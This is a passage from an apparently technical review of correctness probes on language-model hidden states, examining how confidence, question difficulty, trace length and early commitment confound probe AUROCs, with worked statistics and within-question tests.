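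They then trained a linear probe to tell which conversations contained the error, and compared it with six measures of confidence taken from the model's next reply, including average log-probability, several versions of entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Across five models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.985 and 0.997, while the best confidence measure for each model reached only 0.574 to 0.694. Stated confidence was no more useful, because the models gave almost only the highest or lowest possible value and the two groups had about the same error rate.

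Two further tests support the probe. Holding out whole problems changed its AUROC by at most 0.003. When the training data left out one of the five error types, such as a wrong unit or a result ten times too large, the probe still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91.

However, the wrong value is written in the text, and the probe may just be detecting it there. Goel and colleagues report that averaging the token vectors at layer 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.91 for one model. At that layer a vector depends only on which token it is, so the digits and words of the conversation are nearly enough to predict the label. A probe at the final token starts at exactly 0.500, because that token is the same in both versions. Its rise in later layers shows that the model carries information about the earlier value to the end of the prompt, but a trace of an unusual number would be enough to produce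 that rise.

Some of the baselines also look doubtful. The highest entropy in the reply had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for several models. A constant score gives this value, so the measure may not have varied across cases.

The probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues present this as their main result, and it shows how much detecting an error in the context differs from predicting a wrong answer. The test has limited power because the models solved only about a quarter of the problems even without an error. The probe was also trained to detect errors, and one trained on the final outcome might have done better.

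Minimal pairs are useful for studying correctness probes because they can produce errors that barely affect confidence. A probe that reads only confidence should barely respond to these errors. But a probe that does respond may have detected the wrong value in the text without assessing the reasoning.

### When high confidence predicts an error

A baseline that assumes higher confidence always means an answer is more likely to be right can fail, because the relation between confidence and correctness can change sign. For each of eight models, Althoubi fitted a linear combination of six signals: a probe, answer entropy, answer log-probability, length, agreement and hedging. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, although the model's parameters were identical. A more probable answer therefore counted as evidence of correctness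 with reasoning off, but as evidence of error with reasoning on.

The proposed explanation is that a long trace settles on an answer before the model writes the answer token, so the log-probability at that token measures how firmly the answer was already settled. Under this explanation, a high log-probability is a bad sign among wrong answers. The weight was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of the four others. But for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, it was negative both with reasoning on (−0.379) and with it off (−0.080).

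These weights have no confidence intervals, and each depends on the other five signals. Agreement had by far the largest weight in every model. A negative weight on log-probability therefore means that higher log-probability predicts errors among answers with similar agreement, length and other signals. Higher log-probability could still predict correct answers when used alone. Computing the AUROC of answer log-probability by itself, with reasoning on and with it off, would test the reversal more directly.

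Grünefeld and colleagues found similar changes of direction. Entropy mostly fell more steeply in correct traces. The fall was closer to a straight line in correct traces for Llama-3.1-8B, but in incorrect traces for the reasoning models. Their gradient-based measure of uncertainty about the final answer was lower when the answer was wrong. A trained baseline, unlike a fixed formula, can learn which direction indicates a correct answer for each model.

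Stated confidence may measure something other than correctness in the first place. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The difference

AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

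shows which of the two outcomes a confidence score predicts better.

In four models without reasoning, confidence stated as one of ten labels predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with a gap of 0.05 to 0.26. For the log-probability of the chosen option, the gap was close to zero. The log-probability also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence. In four reasoning models, stated confidence again predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests.

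Stated confidence may predict whether the model withholds an answer better than it predicts correctness, but this gap doesn't prove that it contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If the model withheld every answer rated below some level, the rating would predict that decision almost perfectly even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision to withhold in all eight tests, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. This supports the view that stated confidence partly measures willingness to stand by an answer, as long as log-probability captures most of the evidence about correctness.

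The same study trained two linear probes on Gemma 4 31B, using the hidden state just after the model answered and before it was told that it could withhold the answer. The probe for correctness had an AUROC of about 0.66, which matched a classifier using the three output-based confidence measures. The probe for whether the model would later withhold its answer reached 0.94, about 0.12 above its own confidence baseline. The two probes had nearly perpendicular weights. On these factual multiple-choice questions, then, the hidden state contained a strong signal of whether the model would commit to its answer, but predicted correctness no better than the confidence measures did.

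This contrasts sharply with the large lead Yuan and colleagues found on mathematics. The tasks differ, since Gemma 4 answered without reasoning. The baselines differ too, because Kumaran combined three confidence measures in a trained classifier, while Yuan and colleagues compared the probe with each measure separately. A researcher can also use the two-stage test by asking the model whether it would submit each answer and checking whether the correctness probe predicts that decision better than it predicts correctness.

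### Confidently wrong and hesitantly right answers

Confidence and correctness agree on most answers, and on those a probe that reads either one gives the same result. Wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence and right answers that it gave with low confidence show which one the probe reads. A probe that reads only confidence will rank every confidently wrong answer above every hesitantly right one, so its AUROC on a test set of only these two groups is 0.

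A probe that reads both confidence and the quality of the reasoning may also fall below 0.5 on this set, because every case was chosen so that confidence points to the wrong label. Detecting the signal from reasoning quality requires a second test. This test sorts all the answers into bands of similar confidence and compares the probe's scores for right and wrong answers within each band, where confidence barely distinguishes them.

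| What the probe reads | All answers | Confidently wrong against hesitantly right | Within bands of equal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | above 0.5 | 0 | about 0.5 |
| Confidence and something else about correctness | above 0.5 | either side of 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Only something else about correctness | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |

Yuan and colleagues looked at confident wrong answers but not at hesitant right ones. They report that 65% of wrong traces had a stated confidence of at least 4 out of 5 and a probe score above 0.5 for error. In one example, the model multiplied a daily quantity of milk by 30 to get a weekly total and rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gave a 93% chance of error. But stated confidence averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones, so almost every trace counted as confident. The confident wrong answers that the probe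 flagged are therefore nearly the same set as all the errors it caught. The result also doesn't show how the probe behaves when the model is right but has low confidence.

The choice of confidence measure matters most when building the test set. If a researcher selects cases by stated confidence, a probe that reads token log-probability can still do well on them, because log-probability often predicts correctness better than stated confidence does. It is safer to select cases with a classifier trained on the strongest confidence features available, such as the average and slope of entropy over the trace, plus agreement between samples if there are several per question. Like the probe, this classifier should be trained on questions outside the test set.

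The cutoffs should be ranks, such as the most and least confident quarter of answers within each dataset, because an absolute cutoff can mislead. Ghosh and colleagues called confidence high if it was above 0.5, and found 90 questions with low stated confidence but high agreement, compared with 9 with high stated confidence but low agreement. The imbalance came mostly from the cutoff, because after calibration stated confidence never rose above 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset that they compared. The 90 cases came from only two combinations and the 9 from one, so they are also weak evidence about models in general.

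Confident answers graded as wrong need checking by hand, because they include correct answers that the grader rejected by mistake. Suppose the most confident quarter of 1,000 answers contains 225 that are right and 25 that are wrong, and the grader rejects 4% of the right ones. The group graded as wrong will then contain 34 answers, 9 of them correct, and a probe that gives those 9 a high score will be wrongly penalized. The 4% is not pessimistic. When Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 graded outputs, all five errors were correct mathematics answers that the program had rejected because of their format, and only about 50 of the outputs were mathematics.

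Low-confidence correct answers have a different problem, because many of them are lucky guesses when the questions are multiple-choice. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's correct answers on GPQA were lucky guesses. Open-ended questions largely avoid this problem.

Finally, the groups can be small. If the same 1,000 answers include 25 confidently wrong ones and 100 hesitantly right ones, a probe with no information has an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of

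√((25 + 100 + 1) / (12 × 25 × 100)) = 0.065.

The estimate's 95% interval is about ±0.13, and wider if several answers come from the same question. With 100 cases in each group, it narrows to about ±0.08. Researchers can find more answers that are confident but wrong in tasks with tempting wrong options. On ReClor, a reading test of this kind, Liu and colleagues found that confidence predicted correctness only modestly better than chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, though it worked much better for a 7-billion-parameter one.

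## Separating question difficulty from the quality of the reasoning

Answers matched on step index, length or confidence can still come from questions of different difficulty. Difficulty influences all three as well as correctness, so controlling for one of them doesn't remove their common cause. David's probe, for example, read every trace at the same step index and still had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens.

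Hidden states contain a lot of information about question difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard people had rated each problem. On AMC competition problems, the predictions correlated at about 0.88 with the human ratings. Difficulty estimated from language models' performance was much harder to predict. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on the hidden state after the question and before the first generated token, when the model had not yet written any reasoning. Probes trained on trivia questions predicted whether the model's answer would be right, including on other sets of knowledge questions, and did so better than the model's stated confidence.

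### How much difficulty alone can explain

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured how well a score can predict whether an attempt is correct without using its reasoning trace. Each attempt's score was the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. On 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, this score had an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. On 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts each by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached 0.917. The published correctness probes that Bulut surveys have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

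An AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Some pairs come from the same question and the rest from different questions, so the pooled score splits into two parts:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. A score that depends only on the question ties on every same-question pair, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. In a study with one trace per question, λ is zero. Its pooled AUROC then compares only answers to different questions, and no value of it, however high, can show that the probe detects good reasoning.

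Bulut tested this on a close copy of David's experiment, using public data in which a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. After four tokens, a probe on the hidden states had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Bulut then scored the same probe separately within each of the 22 problems that had enough failures. The average AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed near chance at all ten prefix lengths up to 512 tokens.

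The pooled AUROC also dropped quickly, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 after 32. Bulut attributes the drop to information from the prompt that is present in the early states and fades as the model writes. In David's experiment, accuracy within the easy and hard groups barely changed with prefix length, so the fading may depend on the model or the problems. Bulut also ran the saved solutions through a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight. The compression preserved the pooled result but may have obscured a weak signal.

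The success rate of the other attempts is a good measure of difficulty, but it fails as a baseline for comparing attempts at the same question. Suppose a model gets two of four attempts right. Each correct attempt then has one success among the other three, while each incorrect attempt has two. The success rate therefore ranks every incorrect attempt above every correct one, which gives a within-question AUROC of 0. The right reference for a within-question test is still 0.5.

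### Baselines that see only the question

A researcher with one trace per question can't compare different answers to the same question, but can check whether the probe beats a classifier given only the prompt.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared four such classifiers with a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, using 784 factual questions. One classifier used the words of the question, another used numeric features of the text, and a third also used the subject area. The fourth also used a label for whether the question was about a well-known fact, an obscure one, or an event after the model's training data ended. This label is a rough measure of difficulty, since Qwen3-1.7B answered 62.2% of the well-known questions correctly, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the recent ones.

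For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of the four, which was within the variation between test folds. On obscure questions, it was 2.5 points less accurate. But for Llama 3.2 3B, on two other sets of trivia questions, the probe's lead was between 21 and 25 points.

That lead is not evidence about the quality of reasoning, because the models answered directly and the probe saw only the prompt. Llama's hidden state held far more information than the text features about which questions the model could answer. A probe on a reasoning trace could therefore beat every text-based baseline by a wide margin using only what the model had represented before it started to reason. A probe on the end-of-prompt hidden state, trained on the same labels as the trace probe, is the safer baseline.

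*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared probes on the states before generation and after the answer, using financial questions. The probe on the state after the answer had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 across six combinations of model and dataset, and beat the probe on the state before generation by 0.06 to 0.10 in each. The answer therefore added information, but the probe without access to it already had an AUROC of at least 0.63.

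The end-of-prompt baseline must also be flexible enough to detect information that a linear probe misses. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes on states from before generation to predict whether the majority of five answers would be right. For a 20-billion-parameter model at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network on the same kind of states reached 0.76. A study that used only the linear probe as its baseline in this case would credit the reasoning trace with information that was already present in the prompt.

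### Two sets of logic questions

Kirin tested the difficulty explanation in stages and applied the answer-free protocol to the logic questions. The probe read the first 48 tokens of Ouro's reasoning, and the baseline used only the mean and minimum log-probability of those tokens.

The original set had 599 questions with four answers each, and 45 of its 412 held-out answers were wrong. On this set, the probe far outperformed token confidence, with an AUROC of 0.758 against 0.515. Kirin then checked two facts about each question, its prompt length and the number of proof steps it needed. Together, these reached an AUROC of 0.686 without any access to the reasoning. Adding them to the baseline cut the gain from hidden states from 0.243 to 0.073, and the interval, from −0.014 to 0.162, now included zero.

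Kirin ran that check after seeing the main result, and so generated a new set of 1,164 harder questions, each needing three or four proof steps, with the analysis fixed in advance. The baseline now used six features of the question: the prompt's length, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

The correct option makes sense as a control because the hidden states already contained it, even though nobody would have it for a new question. On the original set, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose and applied it to 155 wrong answers. The probe predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. If the model is more accurate on questions whose answer is "true" than on those whose answer is "unknown", a correctness probe could exploit that difference without measuring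 the quality of the reasoning.

| Question set and baseline | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, token log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Harder set, token log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Harder set, log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
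| Harder set, the same plus the end-of-prompt hidden state | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

With question features included, the gain on the harder set fell from 0.153 to 0.053. Part of this drop may come from a change Kirin made to how the combined probe mixes hidden states with the simple measures. Whether the interval includes zero depends on how the analysis assigns questions to folds. Only 59 of the 735 held-out answers were wrong, which is too few to tell whether the small gain is real.

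The table also does not show how much of the probe's signal reflects question difficulty, and Kirin makes no claim about this. Two predictors with nearly equal AUROCs may rank answers for different reasons, and the combined score of 0.734 shows that the information in the hidden states and the question features overlaps only partly.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question holds question difficulty constant. On the harder set, 43 held-out questions had both correct and incorrect answers, which gave 73 pairs. Kirin's probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of the pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The log-probabilities and question features together did so in 52%.

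The pooled AUROC could not have shown this. The 735 held-out answers form 59 × 676 = 39,884 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and only 73 of those pairs share a question, so the within-question share λ is about 0.002. Raising the probe's within-question score from chance to perfect would have changed the pooled AUROC by about 0.001.

Kirin also scored every answer in the harder set with a probe that was not trained on that question, which raised the number of pairs to 237. The correct answer scored higher in 71% of them. The same analysis of the original set gave 68% of 209 pairs. Kirin ran these larger analyses after obtaining the main result, but they are consistent with it.

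Classifiers that used only the text could also predict correctness. A simple classifier on word and character frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, had a within-question AUROC of 0.719, compared with the probe's 0.740. When Kirin fitted both in the same way, each scored 0.738 across the 237 pairs.

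Yuan and colleagues ran a smaller within-question test on solutions to mathematics problems. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both correct and wrong solutions. Their probe estimates the probability of an error, so wrong solutions should get higher scores. The table lists the models by Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of wrong and correct solutions divided by the spread of the scores.

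| Model | Cohen's d | Average error score, wrong solutions | Average error score, correct solutions | Mixed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.561 | 0.363 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.391 | 0.154 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.481 | 0.278 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.502 | 0.454 | 18 |

The paper's text describes these effects as statistically significant and gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, but the range in its table is 0.13 to 0.69. An effect of 0.13 on 18 problems is far from significant, since a t-test would give a p-value of about 0.6 or more. The effects in the other three rows are in the expected direction.

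The table also shows how far a pooled score can overstate what a probe detects about a particular solution. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, an effect size d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-3B, d = 0.55 gives an AUROC of 0.65, whereas the same model's probe had an AUROC of about 0.95 across problems.

The within-question effect did not appear in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probe had an AUROC of 0.852 across problems, but d was −0.30 on 14 mixed problems (p = 0.447), so wrong solutions had slightly lower error scores than correct ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model was right too often to leave enough mixed problems. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval of roughly −1.0 to 0.4 by the usual approximation. But the small sample can't fully explain why the result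 differs from that for Qwen2.5-7B, which had an effect of 0.63 on only 13 mixed problems.

Bulut points out that these tests used probes on complete solutions. Yuan and colleagues claim that models detect errors from the first reasoning step, based on an AUROC of 0.787 but without a within-question test.

### Wrong answers that come early

A within-question signal still needs an explanation, and in Kirin's data much of it reflected timing. In 185 of the 237 pairs (78%), the wrong answer stated its conclusion before the correct one did. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly. It ranked 52% of the other 52 pairs correctly, which is about chance, but with so few pairs the margin of error is at least 14 points either way. Always choosing the answer that concluded later would have been correct in 78% of all pairs, more often than the probe was.

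Almost all of these conclusions came after the 48 tokens that the probe read, so it was not reading a finished answer. Something in the opening tokens indicated that the model would conclude soon. Kirin describes the pattern as consistent with the model hurrying toward a wrong answer.

Bulut found a similar pattern on mathematics. In a follow-up analysis, Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems to set an upper limit on what a linear probe could find. After four tokens, three problems stood out, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with little reasoning. Length did not explain the third problem's AUROC of 0.78. But that problem had only 17 failures among 256 attempts, and when Bulut shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 probes sometimes reached 0.76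 by chance. The third result is therefore weak evidence of a signal from the content of the reasoning.

There is a good case for treating early commitment as a confound, because it is another form of trajectory length, and a probe can predict a short trace without detecting any error in the argument. Its relationship to correctness also changes with the task. Across questions, long traces usually fail more often, but within these logic questions the shorter trace was usually the wrong one. On GSM8K, how early an answer came barely predicted whether it was correct (AUROC 0.53). There would be no reason to expect a monitor that learned to flag quick answers on logic questions to work on grade-school mathematics.

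An argument against correcting for length is that stopping too soon can itself be the mistake. A model can't reliably solve a logic question that needs three rule applications if it concludes after one. If the probe detects that the model is about to skip the remaining steps, it has found a real fault in the reasoning, and correcting for length would remove the evidence of that fault.

Other work suggests that models often settle on an answer early. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked the scores a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model gave each option as it reasoned through multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of its wrong answers, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint and never changed. In the paper's plotted scores, the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning started (0.285 against 0.268) and fell behind within the first quarter, so the question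 alone had not decided the outcome. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's preference for yes or no usually forms before the answer appears in its text.

This last finding matters for answer-free tests because a prefix can contain no stated answer while the hidden state already encodes one. Kirin's data show little sign of this. In 214 pairs of answers to the same question that ended in different options, a probe on the first 48 tokens matched each answer to its own option only 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The probe could partly predict whether the model would conclude soon, but not which option it would choose.

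An experiment could test whether early commitment causes the errors by taking the prefixes that the probe scores lowest, preventing the model from concluding for a few hundred tokens, and comparing its accuracy with that of the original runs. A clear improvement would mean that the probe had detected a harmful shortcut. If accuracy stayed the same, the early conclusion would more likely be a symptom of a model that was already failing to solve the problem. A check that takes less compute is to compare only pairs of answers that conclude after a similar number of tokens. The 52 pairs in which the wrong answer did not come first are a rough version of this check, and they give no evidence of a signal beyond timing.

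### Where the test gave no clear result

Kirin repeated the within-question test on 2,000 GSM8K problems, reading the first 96 tokens. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs from 93 problems (interval 45% to 61%). Across questions, the hidden states added 0.059 to a baseline of token confidence and problem features (interval −0.039 to 0.156).

A different version of Ouro answered the same 1,164 logic questions, and its probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (interval 46% to 67%). The same procedure gave 72% on the original version. The difference is 14.9 percentage points (interval 2.3 to 26.9), so the two versions seem to differ under this test. But the second version's 32-token prefixes contained little reasoning for the probe to use. The intervals for both tests include chance and a modest real effect, and Kirin calls the tests unresolved.

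### The questions a within-question test leaves out

A within-question comparison uses only mixed questions. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that k independent attempts include both a right and a wrong answer is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that four attempts include both correct and incorrect answers is 88% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.9 and 4% when p is 0.99. A strong model therefore leaves very few of these mixed questions to use. In practice there are even fewer than its average accuracy suggests, because errors cluster on the same questions. About 95% of the usable GSM8K answers in Kirin's test were correct. If the errors had been spread evenly over the 2,000 problems, roughly 280 would have been mixed, but only 93 were.

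The questions that drop out also differ from those that remain. In more than half of the incorrect traces that Subhnil and colleagues studied, the estimated chance of success never exceeded 10%. Such questions rarely produce a correct answer to pair with the wrong ones. A probe that does well on questions with both correct and incorrect answers may therefore be useless on most of the errors a monitor needs to catch, and the within-question score would not show this.

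Drawing more samples helps only up to a point. In Bulut's data, with 256 solutions per problem, 22 of the 128 problems held 94% of all failures. Problems also differ in how many pairs of one correct and one wrong solution they supply. A problem with 128 correct and 128 wrong solutions yields 16,384 pairs, while one with 17 wrong solutions yields 4,063, so evenly split problems dominate an average over pairs. Bulut reports averages weighted by pairs and by failures. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, because pairs from the same problem share solutions and are not independent.

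Choosing questions of medium difficulty yields more questions with both correct and incorrect attempts. For one part of the study, Bulut kept problems that two models had solved between one and five times in six short attempts, then collected new attempts for the analysis. The new attempts matter because a question can have mixed results by luck in the attempts used to select it.

Answers to the same question can still differ in the model's own opinion of them. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers to each question and kept one correct and one incorrect answer where both existed. The same model then judged whether each answer was right. Lu averaged the difference between the hidden states of the correct and incorrect answers to get a direction that question difficulty can't explain, then tested it on cases where the model's judgement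 was wrong.

The direction followed the model's judgement of an answer, even when that judgement was wrong. Lu learned the direction on mathematics and tested it on film trivia, then did the reverse, for four models. In all eight tests, it ranked wrong answers that the model had accepted above right answers that the model had rejected, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874. This doesn't show that the direction contained nothing about correctness, because any probe that reads both variables would struggle on a test set made up only of disagreements between them. Lu therefore estimated a separate direction for correctness, with the judgement balanced out. It ranked the disagreements in the other subject worse than chance in all eight tests.

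Lu used differences of averages, kept only confident judgements and read the state at the final answer token, so trained probes applied earlier in the reasoning may behave differently. Token confidence can't explain Kirin's within-question result, because the baseline that included it was near chance on the same pairs. But Kirin did not ask Ouro to judge its own answers, and the first 48 tokens may reflect such a judgement without lowering the probability of any word.

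## Measuring what hidden states add beyond these variables

Each check so far deals with one variable, so a probe can pass all of them by combining several variables. For example, a probe that combined rough estimates of length and difficulty could beat both a length-only and a difficulty-only baseline without using any information about the quality of the reasoning. The general methods therefore treat the variables as a group. Let h be the hidden state, and let z be a list of surface features for the same trace, such as step index, length, average log-probability and question length.

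Hidden states can't add information to the text so far, because the model computes them from that text by a fixed rule. So, as Subhnil and colleagues point out, no probe on hidden states can outdo a perfect reader of the text. But hidden states can make information easier to extract. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, calls what one can extract with limited means "usable information". Any measured gain therefore depends on which classifiers the researcher allows and on what z contains.

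### The gain over a baseline

The most direct method trains two classifiers on the same questions and labels. One sees only z, and the other sees both h and z. The gain is

AUROC(h, z) − AUROC(z).

It measures what h adds only if z contains every variable that matters and the classifier makes good use of z.

A common shortcut is to train a probe on h alone and report AUROC(h) − AUROC(z). This understates the gain when h and z each contain information about correctness that the other lacks. In Kirin's first GSM8K test, the surface features had an AUROC of 0.731 and the hidden states 0.745, a difference of 0.014. Combining them gave 0.797, a gain of 0.066 over the surface features alone (interval 0.021 to 0.112). The numbers are only illustrative, because that test had the faulty cut and labels described earlier.

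Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Probing*, express the difference in terms of usable information. Let V be the family of classifiers the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y | z) is then the lowest average log loss that any classifier in V can reach when it predicts the label Y from z, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The usable information that h adds is

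I_V(h → Y | z) = H_V(Y | z) − H_V(Y | z, h).

Both classifiers receive z, so the comparison doesn't count information in h that z already supplies. The first classifier receives zeros in place of h so that both inputs have the same shape. The shortcut, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing, estimates I_V(h → Y) − I_V(z → Y) instead. The baseline can also be something other than surface features. For example, if z is the first layer's hidden state, the formula measures what the later layers add.

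With unlimited data, this quantity can't be negative, because the larger classifier can always ignore h. With limited data, the estimate can be negative, because the classifier can easily overfit thousands of noisy inputs. Log loss depends on the predicted probabilities themselves, while AUROC depends only on how they rank examples, so a gain in one may not appear in the other.

The gain in AUROC from adding hidden states needs its own confidence interval, usually from a bootstrap over questions. The researcher draws questions with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, keeping all the answers to each question drawn. The researcher then computes both AUROCs on that sample, and their difference is one estimate of the gain. Kirin repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Drawing single answers instead would treat four answers to one question as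 independent. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of an average is larger by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide as the one from drawing single answers.

The order of the resamples also matters when comparing two models. A script fixed in advance compared two versions of Ouro on the within-question test by sorting each version's bootstrap scores before subtracting them. This paired the lowest score from one version with the lowest from the other, which cancelled most of the variation. The script's interval for the difference was therefore too narrow, at 10.4 to 19.1 percentage points instead of 2.3 to 26.9.

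### A combined probe that ignored the baseline

The gain formula gives the wrong answer if the combined classifier doesn't use z. In Kirin's early analyses, the combined probe joined 24,576 hidden-state numbers with a few surface features, put every column on the same scale and compressed the table with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. On the first 170 logic questions, the four surface features made up 0.016% of the columns and had 0.011% of the weight after compression.

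The flaw was visible in the results, because on 599 fresh questions the combined probe had the same AUROC (0.782) as the probe on hidden states alone. The reported gain of 0.095 was therefore the same gain the shortcut would give. On the harder logic set, the flaw would have given a gain of 0.002 over the baseline with question features, while the corrected analysis gave 0.053.

Kirin corrected this by compressing only the hidden states h and then adding the surface features z uncompressed. A further safeguard is to train a small classifier on z and the probe's score instead of on z and h. Those scores must come from probes that were not trained on the same answers, or the classifier will give the probe's score too much weight.

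To check whether a combined classifier can use the confound variables z, a researcher can temporarily add the true label to z as an extra column and rerun the analysis. The AUROC will be near 1 if the classifier can use z and will barely change if it ignores z.

### How strong the baseline has to be

A small gain over a strong baseline is better evidence that hidden states add information than a large gain over a weak one. Subhnil and colleagues required a lead of 0.05 AUROC over the strongest baseline without hidden states, and the interval around that lead had to exclude zero. For predicting whether a trace ends in the right answer, that baseline was the gradient-boosted decision tree classifier that used eleven text features.

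| Predictor of the final label | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Boosted trees on eleven text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Probe's lead over the boosted trees | 0.035 (0.032 to 0.039) | 0.036 (0.032 to 0.040) |
| Gain from adding the probe's score to the text features | 0.037 (0.034 to 0.040) | 0.041 (0.037 to 0.045) |

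The test used about 120,000 traces, so the intervals are narrow enough to show that the lead is real but smaller than the margin. With logistic regression on the same features as the baseline, the lead would have been 0.059 for the smaller model and 0.071 for the larger, and both would have passed. The verdict therefore depended on the choice of baseline classifier. The eleven features also leave out token probabilities and everything about the question, so a fuller baseline might narrow the lead further.

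The same study shows how narrowly a classifier can meet or miss the margin. A second classifier separated problems the model had almost no chance of solving from problems it lost partway through. Its inputs came from a transcoder, a network that re-expresses part of each layer as a very long list of mostly inactive features. Each of six repetitions compared the classifier with the strongest of twelve baselines. It led by 0.055 on the larger model, which met the margin, and by 0.049 on the smaller, which didn't. Reordering the rows of identical inputs was alone enough to move a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01. Given the hidden states directly, the same kind of classifier did worse than the strongest baseline on both models, with 0.646 against 0.666 and 0.580 against 0.618.

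Kirin's first answer-free set gives a very wide range of results for one probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, and each competitor saw only the text or the token probabilities:

| Competitor | AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and minimum token log-probability | 0.515 | 0.243 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.206 |
| Word and character frequencies | 0.641 | 0.118 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 | −0.012 |

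A paper that reported only one row of this table could conclude that hidden states add a great deal or nothing, depending on the row. DeBERTa, the strongest reader, was not reliable either. After Kirin relabelled the answers by the first final answer, its AUROC fell to 0.523 while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777. With so few wrong answers and one random seed per reader, a fine-tuned baseline can fail by chance. It is safer to train several readers with several seeds and choose among them on the training questions.

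Fine-tuned models that read only the text can also outperform probes by a wide margin. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested ways to catch an AI agent that fills in details the user never gave, such as the date of a flight. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, a linear probe on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.674 for token entropy and 0.915 for a fine-tuned text-only model of similar size. The comparison is loose because the text-only model's score covers all 303 cases, while the probe's excludes the roughly one quarter in which the agent chose the wrong tool. With a Llama-based model, the text-only model's lead over the probe was smaller, 0.903 against 0.833.

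### Comparing within bands

Stratifying doesn't need a combined classifier. The researcher sorts answers into bands with similar z and compares correct answers with incorrect ones only inside each band. If band b has m_b correct answers and n_b incorrect ones, it supplies m_b·n_b pairs, and the stratified AUROC is

Σ m_b·n_b·AUROC_b / Σ m_b·n_b.

This is the share of same-band pairs that the probe orders correctly, with ties counted as half. The within-question comparison is the special case where each question is its own band.

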